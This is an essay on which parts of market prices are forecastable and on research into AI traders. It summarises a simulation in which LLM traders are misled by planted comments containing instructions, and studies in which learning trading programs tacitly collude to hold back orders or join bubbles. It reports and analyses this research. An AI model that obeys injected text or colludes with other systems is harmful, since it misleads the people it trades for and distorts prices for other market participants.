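Suppose the share costs $100, the strike price is $100, the options expire in a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The right-hand side is $100 − $95.24 = $4.76. If the put costs $6, the call should cost $10.76.

If the call costs $12 instead, a trader can sell the call, buy the put and buy the share for a net cost of $94. In a year, the trader will sell the share for $100, because the put allows a sale at that price if the share is worth less, and the owner of the call will buy at that price if it is worth more. If the trader borrows the $94, they will repay $98.70 and make $1.30 per share without risk.

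When calls are overpriced relative to puts, traders sell calls and buy puts, which pushes the prices back towards put-call parity. This removes the profit and makes the relation between the prices more reliable. Someone who knows the share price, the put price and the interest rate can closely predict the call price, even with no idea whether any of them will be higher tomorrow.

Trading costs limit how closely prices follow the relation. If the call is too cheap relative to the put, the arbitrage requires selling the share short, so the mispricing can persist when shares are as hard to borrow as Palm's were.

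### The price impact of large orders

Traders can also forecast how far a large order will move the price on average. Researchers call the whole of such an order, including all the pieces, a metaorder. If Q is its size, V is the volume of shares that normally trade in a day, and σ is the daily volatility, then the average impact is approximately

I(Q) = Y·σ·√(Q/V),

where Y is a number close to 1. Taking Y as 1, in a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent, buying 1 percent of the daily volume should raise the price by about 0.2 percent. Buying four times as much should raise it by about 0.4 percent, only twice as far. In Kyle's model the impact would be four times as large.

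Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured the exponent of Q for shares traded in Tokyo from 2012 to 2019. They split the period in two and measured each share separately in each part. The 2,299 resulting exponents averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated prices that followed an exact square-root law gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation could come from limited data. The exponents for individual traders averaged 0.493, even though the traders used different strategies.

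They had to infer the metaorders by assuming that a trader's consecutive orders belonged together if they were all buys or all sells. The law also applies only to metaorders. Studies of single trades have found exponents between about 0.2 and 0.5. The relation between price changes and all traders' combined order flow becomes close to linear over longer periods.

A trader can use the law to forecast how far an order will move the price, but not to profit from moving it. Suppose a trader buys 4 percent of the daily volume to push up the price, which ends 0.4 percent higher. Because the price rises along a square-root curve, the average purchase costs 0.27 percent more than the starting price. Selling the shares pushes the price back down, so the average sale is only 0.13 percent above the starting price, and the trader loses about 0.13 percent. Other traders could profit by buying first, but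 only if they knew the order was coming.

Economists and physicists disagree about why large orders move prices. In Kyle's model, large orders move prices because they may contain information. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, think most of the effect is a mechanical response to trading, whatever the reason for the trade. They point out that impact depends on the quantity traded, not on how long the trading takes, and that it fades afterwards, whereas impact in Kyle's model is linear and permanent. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that in Tokyo the impact of even the individual pieces of a metaorder follows a square-root law, and presents this as evidence for a mechanical origin. No proposed explanation for the square-root law is generally accepted.

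The square-root law may help explain why predictable orders don't make prices trend. If impact were proportional to size, a few very large orders would dominate price changes, and the variance of those changes would grow faster than time. Under the square-root law, the square of each order's impact is proportional to its size. The average size is finite in the order-splitting model as long as α is above 1, so the variance grows in proportion to time, as in a random walk. *Why financial prices exhibit Brownian motion despite predictable order flow* (2025) solves a model of this kind, and *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* (2026) extends the result to any number of traders and any degree of persistence in their orders.

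*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same combination in Apple's shares. Order signs had long memory and impact grew with the square root of metaorder size, yet the variance of price changes over periods from ten seconds to five minutes stayed within about 9 percent of what a random walk would give. This evidence comes from a single share, with metaorders reconstructed from public data. A price whose variance grows like a random walk's also isn't necessarily a martingale, since someone who detected a large purchase early might still forecast a rise.

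Maitrier and Bouchaud doubt that the square root is enough. In their model, impact fades after each metaorder, so if metaorders were independent, prices would tend to reverse. The variance grows in proportion to time only if different metaorders tend to have the same sign, and Maitrier and Bouchaud cite data in which this happens. Funds could be imitating one another or responding to the same news, which would give herding a larger role than the London evidence suggested. *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* reaches its result even when impact fades, so whether the square root is enough seems to depend on how researchers model the fading.

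### Events that the price already reflects

An event can be almost certain without offering any profit. Suppose one company has agreed to buy another for $50 a share in cash. The target's shares now trade at $49 and will fall to $35 if regulators block the deal. Ignoring interest and risk premiums, the $49 price implies a 14 in 15 chance, or about 93 percent, that the deal will go through.

As with the coin, betting on the likelier outcome earns nothing on average, because someone who buys the share gains $1 if the deal succeeds and loses $14 if it fails.

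Traders who learn that the deal is safer than it seemed will push the share closer to $50. Their trading changes the price but not the regulators' decision, so the event remains as predictable as before. This argument fails when the outcome depends on the price. A company that plans to raise money by selling new shares may have to abandon the plan if its share price falls, so traders who bet on its failure can help cause it.

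The timing of news is often predictable too. Companies usually announce in advance when they will publish their results, so investors know that the share is likely to move sharply that day. Options that expire after the announcement cost more as a result, but knowing the date doesn't help anyone predict whether the share will rise or fall.

| Quantity | How forecastable | Over what horizon | Why competition does not remove it |
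|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Well enough to change what an option is worth | Days to months | Traders put the forecast into option prices, but the causes of the swings remain |
| Signs of market orders | Up to about 75 percent correct for the next order when recent orders point strongly one way, and much weaker later | The next order to about two weeks | Large investors still want to trade, and expected orders move the price less |
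| Relations such as put-call parity | To within trading costs, if shares are easy to borrow | Until the options expire | Arbitrage enforces them |
| Average impact of a large order | Close to a square-root law, though single orders vary widely | While the order is in progress | The impact is a cost to the person trading, and others don't know the order is coming |
| Events such as an agreed takeover | Sometimes almost certain | Until the event | The price reflects the odds, and trading rarely changes the outcome |
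| Returns on the whole market | Weakly | Several years | The forecastable part may be a reward for risk |

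## When the market argument carries over to other agents

Writers on capable agents have borrowed two ideas from markets. One is that patterns tend to disappear once people notice them, and the other is that nobody can predict the errors of a forecaster much better than themselves. Both ideas describe share prices reasonably well, but neither shows that capable agents in general behave unpredictably.

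### Patterns that end when people notice them

Yudkowsky called markets "anti-inductive" in a 2009 post. Induction means expecting a pattern to continue because it has held so far. He wrote that induction works for falling apples, but that in a market other people can see the same pattern and trade on it until it disappears.

He applied this to relations between prices as well as to single prices. Suppose two shares usually move in opposite directions. Owning both then seems safe, so funds borrow money to buy both, and both prices rise. When the prices slip, lenders demand more collateral and the funds have to sell both shares at once, so the two prices fall together.

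He suggested that something similar could happen with mortgages. Investors who believe that homeowners default independently buy large pools of mortgages, which lowers mortgage rates, raises the default rate and makes it more likely that many homeowners will default at once. A commenter, Vilhelm S., objected that defaults don't become related just because investors think they are unrelated, and that the investors' models had been wrong from the start. Another commenter, Cyan, replied that companies that lose money on mortgages also employ people who have mortgages, so a bad enough bet could cause defaults to become related, though Cyan didn't claim that this had happened.

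A third, dankane, pointed out that a pattern fades only if someone can profit from trading against it. For example, any two Google shares will keep moving together however many people notice. Yudkowsky listed human behavior among the things ordinary induction works on, so his post doesn't claim that people are anti-inductive outside markets.

### Errors that an observer cannot foresee

He later turned the efficient market into a standard for single agents. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. This means you can't tell in advance whether its estimates will be too high or too low, and you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

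Even a very advanced agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if you expect it to guess 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are so light, the agent can think of that too and correct for it. Its guess is then like the short-term price of a large company's shares, which may turn out to be badly wrong even though nobody could have reliably predicted the direction of the error.

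The law of iterated expectations, which Samuelson used in his proof, shows what this requires. Suppose the agent's estimate of a quantity v is E[v | Ω], where Ω is its information set, and your own information set I contains nothing that isn't in Ω. Your forecast of its error is then

E[ v − E[v | Ω] | I ] = E[v | I] − E[v | I] = 0.

The agent must know everything you know and use it correctly. If you know one relevant fact that it doesn't, you may be able to foresee its error, as the clerk with the draft ruling could foresee the market's error.

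*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a later restatement from If Anyone Builds It, uses the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. He is efficient relative to most players, so they should doubt their own analysis when one of his moves looks bad. He is not efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish. Efficiency requires a large gap in skill, because an opponent who is only somewhat better than you will usually win but will still make some blunders that you correctly recognize.

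Arbital also limits the comparison with markets, because markets set prices but don't choose strategies. Nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear power plant and be confident that no human could propose a better design. Corporations do choose strategies, but outsiders can often see their mistakes. A company's share price may jump when it fires a chief executive whom investors had long considered a bad choice. Those investors had no way to profit from correcting the error, so it could last for years.

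In the discussion of the definition, one commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence need a property as strong as efficiency. An AI system could surpass people in some ways and raise the same safety problems while still making errors that people can foresee. Someone replied that efficiency is plausible for an agent with enough cognitive power, and that the concept can be used to answer people who expect such an agent to follow an obviously flawed plan, but conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do.

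### From errors to behavior

Suppose a route planner estimates that a trip will take 30 minutes by highway and 40 by the coast road. Nobody can predict whether its estimates are too high or too low, so the highway may take 26 minutes or 34. Anyone with a map can still predict that the planner will choose the highway. A worse planner that sometimes confused the two roads would be harder to predict. If the good planner chose the coast road, a sensible driver would suspect an accident on the highway.

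The planner is predictable because an observer can work out the best route, but most observers can't work out the best move in chess. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. This kind of uncertainty is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

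Even so, an observer who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still expect it to win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 percent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the same probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are identical for the two players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play, a perfect player's moves are easy to predict as well.

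Poker players have a different reason to be unpredictable. If a player bet heavily only with good cards, opponents would soon learn to fold, so skilled players sometimes bluff. An opponent may know how often a player bluffs but not whether the player is bluffing now.

A single agent can be hard to predict because its problem is hard or because an opponent would exploit a correct prediction. It can also be efficient and easy to predict. None of these cases involves rivals removing a pattern by trading on it.

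### Six conditions

The market models and evidence suggest when competition will remove a predictable pattern from an outcome.

1. Someone gains by acting on the forecast. Traders have no reason to remove a price rise that is smaller than their costs or that only compensates them for risk.
2. Acting on the forecast moves the outcome against it. People who buy wheat on Thursday shrink Friday's rise, but people who bet on a takeover don't change the regulators' decision.
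3. Enough rivals can act, cheaply and quickly. Kyle's lone insider moves the price only part of the way to the share's value, and few traders could correct Palm's price while its shares were hard to borrow.
4. The rivals' information and methods differ. If everyone makes the same error, nobody trades against it. Rivals who share correct information can remove a pattern very fast, so what matters is that they don't share the same blind spots.
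5. The rivals don't restrain one another. Kyle's informed traders would reveal less if they limited their orders together.
6. The outside forecaster knows no more than the rivals do.

Even when all six conditions hold for a price, the orders that produce it can be quite predictable. Outcomes can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to competition, as with a coin toss.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about one optimizer among other agents that adapt to it. If the optimizer exploits a pattern in the others' past behavior a little harder, its performance changes by the gain it would make if nobody reacted, plus the effect of the reactions. Suppose the gain would be 3 and the reactions lower its performance by 5. The optimizer then ends up 2 worse off, even though tests on past data showed an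 improvement. The result requires that the others respond as well as they can, that their responses change smoothly and hurt the optimizer, and that the pattern depended on the others not adapting.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine an evening in 2027 when AI reservation systems make phantom bookings and restaurants respond by overbooking. A booking no longer reliably means that a guest will come, so the reservation system works less well. It is not necessarily less predictable, because adaptation can replace one pattern with another, and an observer could learn to forecast the overbooking.

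### Prices, roads and standards

Share prices, congested roads and common standards meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Shares in a large company | Two congested roads | A common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains by acting on the forecast? | Traders | Drivers who save time | Buyers whose equipment works with other people's |
| Which way does acting move the outcome? | Against the forecast | Against the forecast | Towards the forecast |
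| Can enough rivals act? | Usually | If enough drivers know the travel times | Yes, but this speeds up agreement |
| Do they differ? | Usually | Less so if most follow one app | Less and less as one standard takes the lead |
| Do they restrain one another? | Rarely | Rarely | They often coordinate openly |
| Who might know more? | Insiders | Road authorities | Large manufacturers |
| What is hard to forecast? | The direction of the next price change | Which road will be quicker | Which standard will win, before one takes the lead |

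Suppose 3,000 commuters choose between a highway and a back road. The highway takes 20 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and the back road takes 30 + y/100 minutes when y cars use it. If 2,000 people take the highway and 1,000 take the back road, both trips take 40 minutes and nobody can save time by switching. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium.

Suppose drivers who don't know the travel times split evenly between the roads. If nobody knows the times, the highway takes 35 minutes and the back road 45. If 10 percent know, they all choose the highway, which is still faster at 36.5 minutes, compared with 43.5 for the back road. The gap closes once a third of the drivers know the times. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, a 2023 paper on informed drivers, describes the same process in general terms. It adds that in heavy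 traffic, informed drivers may fill the highway beyond its capacity before the times are equal, and keep choosing it because it is still quicker.

Once both roads take equally long, nobody can forecast which will be quicker, much as nobody can forecast an abnormal return. But a traffic engineer can still forecast that about 2,000 cars will take the highway and that the trip will take about 40 minutes.

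Drivers' reactions can also create a predictable pattern. If all 3,000 choose whichever road was quicker yesterday, they might all take the highway today, which would then take 50 minutes while the back road takes 30. Tomorrow they would all take the back road, which would then take 60 minutes while the highway takes 20. Anyone who noticed the alternation could always pick the quicker road.

In simulations for *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), drivers who responded to current travel times around a stalled vehicle caused strong swings of this sort. The results improved when drivers responded to anticipated times instead, and in a version where congestion didn't begin suddenly, traffic settled almost exactly at equal travel times. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, also found swings in a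 model where most drivers use apps. They propose steadying traffic by controlling how fast drivers react, so quick reactions don't always remove patterns.

Unpredictable differences can still be wasteful, as in the minority game. If 2,500 people take the highway on one day and 1,500 on the next, each road averages 40 minutes over the two days, but the average commuter spends nearly 42, because each road carries more people when it is slow. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) also reports that real travel times exceed the Wardrop prediction because drivers fail to coordinate.

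*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic as an example of a self-negating forecast, since announcing that a road is clear helps to fill it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that at least one public forecast will come true as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

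For example, suppose that if drivers hear a forecast that a fraction f of them will take the highway, a fraction 1 − f/2 take it. A forecast of one half would be wrong, because three quarters of the drivers would then take the highway, but a forecast of two thirds would be correct.

If everyone at El Farol trusts the forecast, attendance isn't a continuous function of it. A forecast of 60 brings all 100 people, and a forecast of 61 brings nobody. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that even then a forecaster can learn to be right on average by choosing forecasts partly at random. Publishing 60 in a randomly chosen 60 percent of weeks and 61 in the rest gives an average attendance of 60, close to the average forecast. But the forecast is wrong by about 40 or 60 people every week. Perdomo stresses that forecasts can be right on average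 while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

A common standard reverses the second condition. Suppose two kinds of charging plug are on sale, and people want the one most others will have. If they all expect the same plug to win, they buy it and it wins, whichever plug it is. Many capable buyers who respond quickly to forecasts will settle on a plug sooner, and afterwards anyone can predict what the next buyer will choose. Before that, the winner may be hard to predict because small early differences can decide it, as Trivedi and colleagues note of coordination problems in general.

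A trusted forecaster could also decide the winner by announcing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to forecast well: learning what will happen and steering events towards the forecast.

Sometimes even the direction of the response is uncertain. When a prediction market favors a candidate, the candidate's supporters may become complacent, or the lead may attract more support. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that if a candidate given an 85 percent chance loses, researchers can't easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or helped cause the loss. Even if such forecasts were accurate, the favored candidate would lose 15 percent of the time.

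### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. Before the person chooses, a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it forecasts that the person will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

The unpredictability of prices gives no reason to think such a predictor is impossible. Prices become hard to forecast because many rivals act on forecasts and their actions move the price. Here one person chooses without rivals, and can't react to the forecast because they can't see it. Grunberg and Modigliani would have called this forecast a private prediction.

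If the closed box were transparent, the person could make either forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the closed box was full and only the closed box when it was empty. This would work because the person could see the forecast, and it would require no special ability.

Some people who trade in markets are predictable. In the working paper *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained simple models on the past trades of American mutual fund managers from 1990 to 2023. The models correctly predicted 71 percent of the managers' quarterly decisions to buy, sell or hold a share, significantly more than always guessing the most common decision would have. For some managers, the models predicted nearly every trade in a quarter.

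In the road example, by contrast, the total is easier to predict than any one driver's choice. If each of the 3,000 commuters independently takes the highway with a probability of two thirds, no forecaster can predict a given driver's choice correctly more than two thirds of the time. But the number on the highway will be within about 50 of 2,000 on 95 percent of days. We can therefore infer little about how predictable a group's members are from how predictable the group's outcome is.

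Newcomb's problem usually assumes a predictor that is almost always right, but the puzzle still arises at an accuracy of 71 percent. A person who treats their own choice as evidence about the closed box expects more money from taking only that box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Others reject this reasoning however accurate the predictor is, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

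Fund managers also weren't trying to fool the models, although some had reasons to avoid being predictable. Cohen and colleagues found that managers were harder to predict when they faced more competition or had more of their own money in the fund. The least predictable managers outperformed the most predictable by about 0.8 percentage points over the following year. These are correlations, so competition may not have made managers harder to predict. Even in competitive categories, the models could predict much of what individual managers did.

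## What AI traders do to the predictability of prices

AI traders could make prices harder to forecast by removing patterns that people miss or are slow to act on. They could also create patterns if many of them make the same mistake or learn to jointly limit their trading. Evidence from real markets covers only a few years and is mostly about the removal of old patterns. In simulated markets, patterns disappear in some cases and appear in others.

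### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the latest version of the study, from October 2025, the headlines run from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the price movements that followed the headlines.

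Portfolios based on GPT-4's answers got the direction of the market's first reaction right on about 90 percent of days. Traders couldn't profit from this, because prices had already moved before they could act. But prices tended to keep drifting in the same direction for another day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying shares with good overnight news and selling short those with bad news earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before trading costs.

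A trader who replaced the whole portfolio every day would open and close both sides daily, and a cost of 0.085 percent per trade would use up the entire gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

The strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio (average return divided by standard deviation) fell throughout the period. The last column gives a rough standard error, which depends mainly on the length of each period.

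| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang expected a decline, because their model predicts that prices will absorb news faster as LLMs improve and more investors use them. They call the figures only "suggestive evidence". The timing is a problem for their explanation, because the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The later drops are small enough to be due to chance, and even the whole fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is only about twice its standard error.

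Lopez-Lira told i3 Invest in an interview, *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. The study also found that prices responded quickly to earnings reports and clinical trial results, leaving little drift to exploit, but slowly to share trades by company insiders and presentations at specialized conferences. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) suggests that the obstacle is the difficulty of combining information scattered across many documents, not a lack of attention from investors.

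### An agent that searched for its own information

An AI agent that searches the web can do some of this combining. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had an LLM score every share in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, on each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026. The model chose its own searches and sources, and scored each share from −5 to 5. Chen and Pu collected the scores before the next market opening, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced them.

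They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the 20 highest-scoring shares at the opening auction and selling them at the next day's. This portfolio gained about 50 percent over the nine months, compared with 26 percent for the index. Its abnormal return, adjusted for six standard sources of return, averaged 0.184 percent a day. Chen and Pu estimated that trading costs would take less than a tenth of this, because shares in large companies are cheap to trade.

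The abnormal return was only 2.46 times its standard error, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.04 to 0.33 percent a day. The gain shrank quickly when the portfolio included more than the 20 highest-scoring shares, and the lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that this is because good news produces consistent reports online, while companies and social media obscure bad news. Nine months is also too short to rule out that the model favored a kind of company that happened to do well, and a standard risk adjustment could miss this.

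Other evidence on autonomous systems is weaker. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that LLMs could beat the market under some conditions, but not reliably without human oversight. With simple conversational prompts, their classifications were only slightly better than chance.

The decline of the headline strategy is compatible with Chen and Pu's result. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that little profit should remain in having a model read headlines once many investors can do it for almost nothing. A harder search can still be profitable until enough rivals do it too. But the two studies use different companies, periods and methods, so they don't show that profits moved from one kind of information to the other.

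### A model of how AI shortens a signal's life

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, propose a formula for how quickly a profitable signal fades when many institutions use AI. Its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength, is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra decay that AI traders cause. If price impact stays the same, δ is proportional to the fraction of institutions that use AI and to the correlation between their signals.

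Meng and Chen set θ to 0.012, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. With 70 percent of institutions using AI and a correlation of 0.6, they calculate a half-life of 18 months, so δ must be about 0.027. If the correlation were 0.3 and price impact stayed the same, δ would halve and the half-life would be about 27 months.

These half-lives are predictions from a theory, not measurements of real signals. Meng and Chen based θ on McLean and Pontiff's work on published anomalies. They cite a survey in which 91 percent of asset managers said they used AI or planned to, but that is weak evidence of how much they trade on it. In the paper's empirical section, the reported 42 percent rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios from 2013 to 2024 comes from simulated portfolios that Meng and Chen adjusted to match patterns in regulatory filings. The hedge fund returns are also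 simulated.

The theory also predicts that AI traders will earn no abnormal return, after their costs, once every institution uses similar AI. Prices could still be predictable to a trader who uses a different method. In the model, AI signals are correlated because they contain a common error. If that error makes every system overvalue the same share, their purchases push its price further above its value, and the trader with the different method could forecast the fall.

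### Simulated markets where the value is known

Researchers who simulate a market know what the asset is worth, as they do in a laboratory market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated an asset worth $100 for the first third of the 100 rounds, $120 for the second third and $90 for the last. Each market combined noise traders with copies of one LLM (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Purchases raised the price and sales lowered it.

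The price followed the asset's value more closely as LLMs replaced noise traders. With only LLMs trading, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest gap because it traded most heavily for each dollar of mispricing, while Sonnet was the most cautious. But the traders could see an estimate of the value, so they only had to trade towards it.

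In another version, all the traders read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. A trader who believed this when the display showed $120 would value the asset at about $92 to $96. With only LLMs in the market, the average gap rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

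Anyone who knew the comments were false could have forecast whether the price would be too high or too low. The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions in what they read.

LLM traders can also misprice an asset without being misled. In Ouyang and Sui (2026), *Dissecting AI Trading*, 20 copies of the same model traded a share for 20 rounds. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 each round, cash earned 5 percent interest, and the experimenters bought back every share at a fixed price at the end, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout. Traders couldn't borrow money or sell short.

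Averaged over all the markets, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. The typical error varied widely among the 14 models. It was about 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B, and about 7 with Gemini 2.0 Flash but 0.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With DeepSeek V3, the price was almost exactly right.

The traders tended to extrapolate. When the price had just risen by 10 percent, they raised their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points, although the share's value hadn't changed. The price also tended to rise in the round after traders offered to buy more shares than others offered to sell. Vernon Smith and colleagues found the same pattern among human traders in 1988.

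That pattern doesn't necessarily mean the traders overlooked a profit. Their updates covered past prices, total trading volume, and their own trades and holdings, so they may not have known how many orders went unfilled. The long rise and fall of prices around a known value is better evidence of a mistake. Ouyang and Sui could make bubbles smaller or larger by adding instructions that discouraged or encouraged particular biases.

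### Joining a bubble

In a market where prices depend on what people expect, a capable trader may do better by following a bubble than by resisting it. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this with 15 LLMs, using an experiment that Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 rounds and earned more the closer they came. The asset paid an average dividend of 3, the interest rate was 5 percent, and the price in each round was

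price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, the asset's value. If they always forecast 105, the price is about 103, so their forecasts are off by only about 2 and they earn 91 percent of the maximum, even though the price is far above the asset's value.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The table compares markets of six identical agents with the original human markets. Its average prices are derived from the study's average overpricing.

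| Agents | Runs with a bubble | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 |
| Humans | 83% | 204 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models are the most likely to produce bubbles. Weaker models extrapolate too crudely, and the strongest correctly value the asset at 60. They also found that a model must tend to make aggressive forecasts, so ability can't be the only factor. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

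When six different models traded in one market, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, though only two of the six had formed bubbles on their own. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm rounds, so knowing which models were present and seeing half the run wasn't enough to forecast the outcome.

When one agent running a stronger model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast a price near 60. This earned less than it could have, so the agent switched to extrapolating the trend. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini and a maximum of 1,300. Gemini made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller.

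Agents in this market can only submit forecasts, and a higher forecast raises the price, so they can't sell short to correct a price that is too high. As in the dollar game, agents earn rewards by anticipating the others, not by correcting them.

### When traders must pool what they know

Prices can also fail to reflect information that traders collectively hold. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private clues that together always revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question. The traders then traded a contract that paid $1 or nothing depending on the answer. An automated market maker accepted every trade, so they never had to wait for a partner. In theory, rational traders would always bring the price to the correct value.

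The experiment began in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each trader had to reason about only one other trader's clue. The hardest level was based on a puzzle in which people can see whether others' faces are dirty but can't see their own. They have to infer whether their own face is dirty from how the others act, which depends on what the others can see.

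In the median market, the contract for the correct answer cost almost $1 at the two easiest levels, 73 cents at the third and 50 cents at the hardest. A price of 50 cents contains no information about the answer, even though the traders' combined clues revealed it. An observer with all the clues would have expected to make 50 cents a contract, but no single trader had them all.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than earlier ones at the three easier levels but failed about as often at the hardest. More of their failures left the price near 50 cents, whereas the earlier models had often been confident in the wrong answer. Letting the traders post messages, trade for longer or read about the results of earlier markets didn't reliably help.

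### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders may also keep information out of prices because trading less earns them more. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market related to Kyle's in which the informed traders are reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from their own profits. These programs are much simpler than LLMs. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, usually picks the order with the highest estimate, and then adjusts that estimate based on how much the order earned.

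The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less than competing traders would, and their joint profits stayed above the competitive level. As a result, the price reflected less of their information.

Suppose two traders know that a share with an average value of $100 is really worth $110. In Kyle's model, competition between them brings the price to $106.67 on average. If they limit their orders to maximize their joint profit, the average price is only $105. Dou and colleagues identified two ways in which learning programs can come to limit their orders like this.

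One way the programs keep each other's orders small is by punishment. Each program places small orders as long as the price moves about as far as small orders would move it. If the price moves further, the program treats this as a sign that a rival has traded more, and places large orders for a while, which cuts everyone's profit. This threat discourages large orders. It works only if noise trading is light, since otherwise the programs can't tell a rival's order from a noise trader's. Dou and colleagues found that it also requires a market in which prices are not very efficient to begin with.

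The other is a learning bias, which can persist with heavy noise trading or efficient prices. In the earlier example of the lone insider, an order for 1,000 shares earns $5,000 on average and an order for 500 earns $3,750. If noise traders happen to buy 1,000 shares, the price rises by another $5, so the large order earns nothing and the small one earns $1,250. After a few such draws, a program may rate the large order below the small one and stop using it, so it never learns that it was unlucky. If a lucky draw makes the program overrate the large order, it keeps placing that order, and later results correct the estimate. Large orders have more variable profits, so programs are more likely to abandon them by mistake. When several programs share this bias, they all trade less, and each benefits from the others' smaller orders.

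The two explanations predict different reactions when one trader suddenly places a larger order. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one trader to place a larger order for one round in the copy, and comparing the rival's later orders in the two versions. In their main trading market, the learning programs had moved 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel, but the rival didn't react to the larger order, which was profitable. Programs that considered only the current round, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu let programs also learn from orders they hadn't placed.

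With very little noise trading, the rival did respond, but only weakly, and deviating was still profitable. Tran and Yu therefore support the learning-bias explanation but found no effective punishment in trading. The same kind of program did punish rivals in a game where firms set prices for customers.

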